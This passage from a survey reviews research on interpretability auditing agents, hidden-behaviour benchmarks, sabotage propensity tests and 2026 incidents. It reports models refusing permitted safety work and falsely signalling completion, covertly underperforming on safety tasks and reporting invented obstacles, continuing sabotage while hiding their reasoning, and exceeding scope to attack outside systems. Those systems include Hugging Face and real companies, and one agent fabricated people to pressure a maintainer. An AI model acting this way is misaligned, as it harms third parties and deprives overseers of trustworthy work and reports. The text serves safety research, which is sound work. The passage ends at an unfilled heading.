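Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) compared black-box and white-box access using agents in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback.

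Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers varied two parts of the training. Half the targets learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving this way. All the targets then learned not to confess. In the milder form of this training, a target imitated evasive replies. In the stronger form, it also learned to avoid the confessions it had previously made.

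The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten correct, which is a generous rule. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every target with each of 13 tool set-ups, for a total of 11,648 runs.

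With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best set-ups added black-box tools:

- Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format (58.0 per cent).
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2 per cent).
- Prefilling supplies the opening words of the target's reply (51.6 per cent).

In all three techniques, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of inputs and the agent received the results together. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat.

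Five other set-ups used white-box tools: an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Source of the behaviour | Secrecy training | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
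| Conversations | Milder | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Even the 6.7-point gain in the first row is uncertain, because the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 7 points if every run were independent. Comparing results target by target might narrow that margin. Results also varied widely between the tools included in the average. Steering the targets towards honesty cut success across all 56 targets from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, whereas activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

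These set-ups don't correspond neatly to black-box and white-box regimes. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle worked from 50 fixed prompts and returned filtered readings, and the agent couldn't write its own experiments. AuditBench therefore compares chat with something like fixed tools and provides no evidence on remote code or direct access to weights. The black-box tools that performed best need control over the raw text that the target receives, so a developer who allows only ordinary chat would lose them too. Allowing them looks like a way to make a restricted regime more useful without revealing anything about the model's internals.

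### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

One target expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and then given milder secrecy training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to keep asking ordinary questions about AI policy until the bias appeared.

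Other tools did better than the SAE. The activation oracle led to success in 14 of the 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion each did so in 15 when the auxiliary model wrote the inputs. The researchers had used this target and 11 others while developing their tools, so all of these results may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

In other cases the agent had good evidence but didn't use it. One target cheats at impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. The SAE picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for cheating.

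Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it has several causes. One is that agents neglect tools; in two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple form of text completion, the agent never called it. Another is that they follow false leads, as when targets steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. Black-box tools can also lower success. Some agents received summaries from Petri, an automated tester that puts models through many scenarios. Agents that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and success in this set-up fell to 30.9 per cent.

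A usefulness score measures the agent and its tools together. If access to activations doesn't improve the score, the activations may contain no relevant evidence, the tool may present the evidence badly, or the agent may fail to follow it up. A better underlying model or interface is likely to help only with the last two problems, and a developer can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

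### When the target explains itself

Another difficulty is that some targets reveal their hidden behavior when asked. A white-box tool may then seem useful only because it prompts the agent to ask a better question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that controls for this by varying how truthfully the target explains itself.

The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question describes a case using ten fields. In one scenario, the question is whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight and whether logging is on. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. A third of the models were trained to explain their answers truthfully, a third were not trained to give explanations, and a third were trained to give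 a confident explanation based entirely on the wrong fields.

Every method started from the same ten questions and the target's answers, so a white-box method couldn't do better just by using more questions. A language model used the questions and answers, together with the output of at most one tool, to work out the rule. A second language model then applied that rule to 90 new cases.

The design follows from a bound on how much any white-box tool could add:

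$$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, $D$ the ten questions and answers, $V$ the target's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the target's answer to it. $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about that answer beyond what the predictor already knows. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the internals can't help. The bound applies to the best possible predictor, so a real agent might still benefit from a tool that repeats known information more clearly.

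The table gives accuracy on the new cases. The 90 per cent intervals are roughly ±2 points.

| Evidence used | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the target's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Answers and relevance patching (white-box) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Answers and SAE features (white-box) | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
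| Answers and logit lens (white-box) | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Answers searched for matching decision trees | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to an answer. When the target was truthful, asking it for an explanation worked slightly better than relevance patching. When the target was misleading, its explanation did more harm than good, and relevance patching beat the ten answers alone by 3.7 points. Misleading explanations matter most for control, because a model with a hidden goal has a reason to give them.

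The last row of the table weakens the case for giving agents access to model internals. It shows the result for an ordinary program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, the program scored within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were misleading. It relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. Even so, an agent that analysed its black-box evidence more cleverly might have recovered much of what the gradients provided.

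Access to internals helped more when fewer questions were allowed. With only three answers, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the target gave no explanation or a misleading one. A developer who withholds the internals and also limits an agent's queries may therefore lose more performance than the ten-question results suggest.

The other white-box methods mostly failed because they picked up information the model read, whether or not it used that information. This is a familiar weakness of tools that only read activations. Zhong and colleagues checked for it in 80 models that decide whether to buy a car. Which field a score belonged to explained 47 per cent of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether that field mattered to the decision explained about 2 per cent more. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 per cent.

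The successful method requires gradients, but the agent needs only one score per field, which the server could calculate and return through a fixed tool. For this task, that narrow interface could provide essentially all of the measured benefit of white-box access.

Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude Code to build a better investigator. It ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours, costing roughly $600, and improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points. Better use of the existing tools apparently didn't produce a large gain, at least within a day.

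### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hidden rules and planted quirks may not resemble the puzzling behavior that models show on their own. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called CHIVE to study that natural behavior. An investigator model reads a target model's responses to real users' prompts, picks out something unexpected, then edits the prompt and reruns it to find the cause.

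In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that an example call returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used such cases to test three tools that read activations: SAEs, activation oracles and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. A predictor agent received the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It could make up to five tool calls. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as a negative case if it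 shifted the rate by no more than 15.

None of the tools did better than reading the conversation. This held for two target models and for predictors based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to optimise the prompts and settings, but that didn't help either. A weak investigator therefore doesn't explain this result, though it might explain AuditBench's.

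The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output made that connection explicit for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. An investigator can often find a planted quirk by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. This method doesn't work for natural behaviour, because its cause is already in the prompt.

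The experiment excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could intervene on the model might run nearly the same experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The finding therefore applies to read-only access. It also concerns questions that anyone with chat access could answer by editing the prompt. Internals should be most useful for questions that no prompt edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues take the tools' failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones, but they didn't test the harder ones directly.

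### How the target's training affects the result

Scoring still depends on planted behaviours, but the way researchers plant them can change which tools work.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on models that had learned it directly, but in only 16.3 per cent on models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers.

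The researchers also built quirks into models during normal training instead of adding them afterwards, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. On those models, activation oracles succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time. The strongest results generally depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and real models often have no such counterpart. All the models had about a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

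These results suggest that the usual model organisms make white-box tools look better than they are. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) complicates this conclusion, because it found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. The study re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanations. Their general chat quality had dropped to 86 per cent of the original model's, and another model could easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original's.

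When Wang and colleagues taught models the same rules again using pairs of better and worse answers, most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may have come partly from damaged target models. But the damage could also handicap black-box methods, because a model that has learned to output only "yes" or "no" may give no reasons when asked.

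Wang and colleagues then made 163 model organisms, each with one of three biases in medical reasoning, and had an agent look for the bias. The agent ran on Gemma 4 31B and had 15 turns, and each white-box reading used two of them. All three white-box tools helped on the organisms that recommended lower doses for Asian patients. On those that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, steering lowered the average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Black-box investigation worked best on the organisms that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), which fits Pando's finding that asking the target works when it is truthful.

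An organism's quality was not consistently related to how readable it was with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that works better in early layers. Among organisms with a racial bias, the lens showed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge. Among those with a gender bias, it showed less in those with better chat quality. These are correlations, and 163 variations on three biases provide only three independent examples of which behaviours are easier to find with white-box tools. The results show that a comparison of access regimes should use targets made in several different ways, but not whether better-made organisms would raise or lower the measured value of access overall.

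### Fine-tuning as a form of access

Fine-tuning a model may reveal things that talking to it and reading its activations don't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested this on models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities during evaluations. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a human blue team tried to tell which. For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly.

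The net gain of one model came from changes to three assessments. With training access, the team caught a sandbagger it had previously thought safe to deploy and withdrew its suspicion of an innocent model, but it lost confidence in its correct judgement about the other sandbagger. Five models are too few for a statistical conclusion, and the team began the second phase with what it had learned in the first.

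The underlying technique looked more effective than the score indicated. Training on a single correct answer from an evaluation restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team didn't have time to try this on every model and evaluation during the game. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The probes had given useful warnings in the first phase, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them, so the team didn't rely on them.

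For access control, the attraction of the training test is that an agent could run it through remote training alone.

### Whether the experiments understate the cost

These results may mean that restricting access to model internals currently reduces agents' usefulness only slightly. On average, white-box tools added a few points at best, while good black-box tools added far more. When access to internals did help, as in Pando, a narrow interface could have provided the same benefit.

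The experiments may instead understate the value of access to internals, because the investigators were weak, the tools immature and the targets unrealistic. A stronger investigator might well have made better use of the SAE in AuditBench, but the strong predictors that Karvonen and colleagues tested gained nothing from their tools. The immaturity of the tools is a more convincing explanation. Most of them read activations, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that tracing causes may require access to weights or circuits. None of these experiments let an agent write its own code to work with the internals, so none measured the value of the most permissive access regimes.

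Unrealistic targets could bias the comparison either way. Narrow training leaves traces that white-box tools can find and that real models may lack, but it also helps black-box tools. Text completion found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on AuditBench targets trained on documents, probably because raw text resembles those documents. Text completion's advantage was smaller on targets trained on conversations.

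The hardest targets in AuditBench were trained on conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate on these targets was 22.2 per cent across all set-ups, and no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Restricting access to them appears to reduce success very little, but only because the available tools barely work on them, and a better tool could change that quickly. The first reading therefore seems right about today's tools for finding hidden behaviour, but a developer who acts on it should repeat the comparison whenever the tools or the backbone improve.

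That conclusion does not extend to interpretability as a whole. The survey by Barez and colleagues also covers tracing circuits, which requires internal readings; studying how mechanisms form during training, which requires saved copies of the model from different stages; and attributing a behaviour to particular training examples, which usually requires gradients. With chat access alone, an agent's usefulness score on most of this work would be close to zero, however well it did at finding hidden behaviour.

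## Simulated tests of whether models sabotage research

Withholding a model's internals seems to make an agent only slightly less useful for finding hidden behaviour, but even a small loss is hard to justify if agents never misuse their access. Propensity tests are meant to show whether they would, by giving a model the chance to misbehave without telling it to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run several simulated tests of whether models doing AI research sabotage it. The tests didn't vary what the model could read or change, so they can't be used to rank access regimes. They only help estimate how likely an agent is to attack at all.

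### A simulated job at an AI company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company and had to improve, change or monitor another model. The assistant could secretly sabotage the task, for instance by producing training data that didn't change the other model's behaviour.

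The researchers built each scenario by choosing a setting for four factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Research motive | Safety-related, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or general, such as improving its maths |
| Activity | For example, generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor |
| Threat of replacement | The assistant works on a model with its own name, or on a different one |
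| Autonomy | The assistant works alone, or with a user |

The tests ran on Petri, the automated tester that also supplied summaries in AuditBench. A second model (here Sonnet 4.5) writes the user's messages and makes up the result of each tool call, so no real user or company system was involved. In the standard setup, the second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues therefore copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, so that the tested model would appear to be working in a version Anthropic used internally.

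The evaluator can also return to an earlier point and try another approach if the assistant refuses or suspects it is being tested, so one scenario can produce several conversations. The researchers counted a scenario as sabotage if a grading model flagged any of its conversations.

### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

The grader flagged a small share of scenarios. People reviewed a subset of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a weaker choice. Souly and colleagues couldn't completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

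Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work at all. They objected to making models less able to report wrongdoing, or argued that an AI system shouldn't help train itself without human approval. The motive for the research made the most difference, and it made no overall difference whether the assistant was working on its own replacement.

The test itself caused some of the refusals. The evaluator had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless project into a questionable one. For example, a project to improve a model's maths became a project to make the model solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. But refusals also happened in real work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for AISI's own report on these tests. On another AISI project, it agreed to help only after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the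 early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

An interpretability agent that refuses safety research is less useful under every access regime. If it refuses openly, the developer at least knows to give the job to someone else. But when working alone, these two models often signalled that they had finished a task they hadn't attempted, so a developer who relied on that signal would count the work as done.

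### How much a clean result can show

UK AISI's follow-up in April 2026 used 297 scenarios, all autonomous. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or a pre-release Opus 4.7. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, but the accompanying paper by Kirk, Souly and colleagues adds that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task.

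If a model commits no sabotage in 297 scenarios, and each scenario counts as one independent run, the 95 per cent upper limit on its sabotage rate is 1 per cent. The true limit is higher because many scenarios share the same motive or activity.

This calculation also assumes that the graders catch all the sabotage. If they miss half of it, the limit doubles. In the first study, people reviewed only conversations that the grading model had flagged, and the researchers found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. Two other studies give good reason to expect misses. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) found that human auditors distinguished sabotaged from honest research little better than chance. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín,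 2025) reported that language models labelling SAE features could mislead an overseer. Honest agents also make frequent mistakes, which makes sabotage harder to recognise.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a perfect grader will find no sabotage if a model avoids it because the task looks like a test. Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways.

AISI first looked for unprompted mentions of testing in the assistant's output and written reasoning. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often then carried on as though the situation were real. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but AISI had no access to its reasoning.

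The researchers also showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code, and asked them directly which was more likely to be the test. To check whether models could recognise a test from the simulated environment alone, they ran summaries of the real tasks through the simulation. The best model then picked the test correctly only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

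The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. Models often pointed to the unusually high stakes, which better tools and more natural messages can't hide. Souly and colleagues suggest that this problem may be partly unavoidable, because models don't yet do the most worrying tasks in ordinary use. In the follow-up, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

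A model can also learn from its environment that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that an open-source agent in one of the institute's sandboxes identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite initial countermeasures.

A simple model shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a saboteur recognises a share $t$ of its tests and behaves well in those. In the rest, it attempts sabotage at rate $a$, and the graders catch every attempt. Its chance of a clean record over $n$ independent runs is

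$$\bigl(1-(1-t)\,a\bigr)^n.$$

An honest model always has a clean record, so a clean record multiplies the odds of sabotage by the probability that a saboteur would also have one. With $a$, the chance that a saboteur sabotages a run it does not recognise as a test, at 5 per cent, a clean record over 297 runs reduces the odds by a factor of about four million if the saboteur never recognises a test, 4.4 if it recognises 90 per cent of tests, and 1.2 if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean record does not change the odds.

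Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to one test's prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The results suggest that awareness can affect one version of a model much more than the version before it, though peralice calls the work very tentative and it covers a single environment.

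Anthropic has tried to use models' internals to measure how awareness of being tested influences their behaviour. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports on the model's testing, describes an investigator with interpretability tools that examined each transcript from an automated audit. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the internal readings appeared to connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction. Outside researchers would need access to the model's internals to repeat the measurement.

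### Sabotage that another model has begun

AISI's follow-up included a second test, which measured whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. The researchers gave each model a task history in which another model had started to undermine the research, and presented that history as the tested model's own. They then recorded whether the tested model corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

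Mythos Preview continued in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and the pre-release Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. In 65 per cent of the cases where it continued and the history included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning did not match the account it gave the user, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

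The situation is artificial, but something similar could happen in interpretability research. In a system with several agents, such as *Mechanist*, an agent that starts to sabotage a project will pass its files and notes on to the next agent.

These rates depend on the model accepting the invented history. Kirk and colleagues found little sign that their four models recognised it as someone else's work, but *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models could detect inserted or edited history more often than chance, sometimes from superficial clues such as style or formatting. Opus 4.7's rate of zero is particularly hard to interpret because that model also mentioned being tested notably often.

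### GPT-6 Astra outside its permitted scope

AISI got a very different result in September 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The test simulated the events behind several incidents that summer. AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity task and recorded whether it attacked simulated software outside the task. The usual filters against harmful cyber activity were off.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets outside that scope.

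Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The automated reply it received was to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator who relied on an agent to ask before overstepping would need to make sure that a person answered.

The two sets of results measure different behaviours, so they do not show sabotage rising from zero to 29.2 per cent. The research scenarios tested whether models would secretly do bad work, which would require some reason to oppose the research. Astra needed no such reason, because its attacks were a way of completing its assigned task. The attacks were also easier to score, because a completed attack leaves evidence in the simulated system, whereas a badly chosen experiment may look like an honest mistake. Astra's behaviour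 is closer to tampering by an interpretability agent than to a sabotaged conclusion.

A model that would sabotage research has reason to behave well if it thinks it is being watched, so the research scenarios may understate the risk. The Astra test may instead overstate it, because a model may attack targets more freely if it thinks they are simulated. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. But believing it is in a simulation doesn't make an agent safe, because the Claude models in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had been told they were in a simulation when they were in fact connected to the open internet.

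### What the developers' own tests found

OpenAI's tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks. In AISI's test, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because most internal coding tasks probably offer little reason to overstep, while AISI built its test around a situation in which earlier models had done so.

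That explanation fits another of OpenAI's results less well. Transformer, an AI news outlet, describes a test designed to tempt models to cheat on hard problems, under conditions much like those behind one of the summer's incidents. Astra's cheating rate was 0.0 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated that incident, thought such a sudden fall suggested that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without fixing their cause. AISI's result is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it, because the two tests involved different tasks.

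Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, found low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they weren't substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness. OpenAI later added to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI has since found something closer to research sabotage. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing them as either safety research or capabilities work. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist when the tasks were described as safety research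 and about 16 per cent when they were described as capabilities work. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that it was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra found the tasks questionable but didn't want to refuse openly. If so, the cause is similar to that of the refusals in AISI's first study, but the result is worse for the developer, who isn't told that the work is poor. Sol didn't show the effect.

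GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, performed much like its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An interpretability agent with that tendency could overstate how well its experiments support a conclusion, whether or not it meant to mislead.

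### Using propensity results in a control evaluation

The safety score already assumes that the agent attacks, so a propensity test can't improve it. The two measurements combine only when a developer wants to estimate how often harm will occur in real use. If the agent attempts an attack in a share $a$ of real tasks, and a share $s$ of attempts succeed under an access regime, the rate of successful attacks is

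$$r = a\,s.$$

In the invented example used earlier, an agent with direct access to the weights succeeded in a third of its attempts to steal them. It would steal them once in every 300 tasks if it tried in 1 task in 100, and once in every three if it tried every time. Restricting access reduces $s$, which the developer can measure by instructing a red team to attack. A model that recognises tests can pass a propensity test even when $a$ is large, so the developer should not relax a restriction because of a clean record alone.

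Positive results deserve more weight. After AISI's test, a developer can't reasonably assume that Astra will stay within its permissions when a task is difficult and exceeding them would help. The exact rate may not apply to interpretability, but the red team should include agents that exceed their permissions to finish a task as well as agents that want to cause harm. Even a rough estimate of $a$ would also help the developer predict what share of a monitor's alarms will be false.

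Refusals and poor effort belong in the usefulness score. The matched descriptions in OpenAI's test suggest a way to measure them without proving intent. A developer could give an interpretability agent the same model organism and the same questions in two separate runs, describing the work as a safety investigation in one and as routine debugging in the other. A lower score under the safety description would indicate a problem, whether the cause was sabotage, reluctance or excessive caution. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like Astra's (10 against 16 per cent), the developer would need about 490 independent checklist items under each description, and more if many items came from the same task. An agent that recognised the comparison could work equally hard in both runs, so the developer should also compare the quality of the agent's real work on safety investigations and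 routine debugging.

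## Incidents in which agents exceeded their access

A safety score applies only to the access an agent actually has. Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. None of the agents was doing interpretability research, but the incidents are relevant to it because the agents had abilities that their operators had not intended or had not thought through.

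### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, with its usual filters against dangerous cyber activity switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access and fetch software only from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents shared this server and could use it to leave messages for one another. They could also reach the internet through flaws in the server.

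Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the production server processes that handle its datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Inside OpenAI, agents took control of the package server and replaced a trusted file there. OpenAI found no sign that any other task had used the replacement.

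Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. They already knew how to produce the secret answer for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

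Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken over the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

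OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour, so wiping the server probably didn't erase what the model had learned. A control evaluation that resets the agent's workspace between runs could miss progress carried over through training.

In June, the monitor raised an alert, but nobody stopped the run. A referee should therefore count an attack as successful if staff let it continue after the monitor flags it.

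### Open internet access at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports breaches of three organisations. In each case, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside testing partner, Irregular.

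In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

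Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In a later, harsher assessment, it said its pre-release audits had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". The Opus 4.7 runs support the harsher view, because in all four the model recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

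AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking task with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, which let them download tools. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

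AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The activity began on 25 July and continued until the 28th, when a general security monitor detected unusual data leaving the system. AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

The table sorts the incidents by the rights used earlier to define access regimes, and extends exfiltration and tampering to outside systems.

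| Incident | Access on paper | Access in force | Rights wrongly available | Attack class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated agents, no internet | A shared message board and the open internet | Read, change, run and send out | Exfiltration and tampering |
| Anthropic | No internet | Open internet | Send out, which led to reading and changing outside systems | Exfiltration and tampering |
| AISI | Open internet | Open internet | None by mistake, but the right to send out had no limit on its use | Mainly attempted tampering |

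None of these incidents is a clear case of sabotaged conclusions. OpenAI's agents came closest, because much of their work on the message board was an attempt to make an invalid solution look valid.

### What applies to interpretability agents

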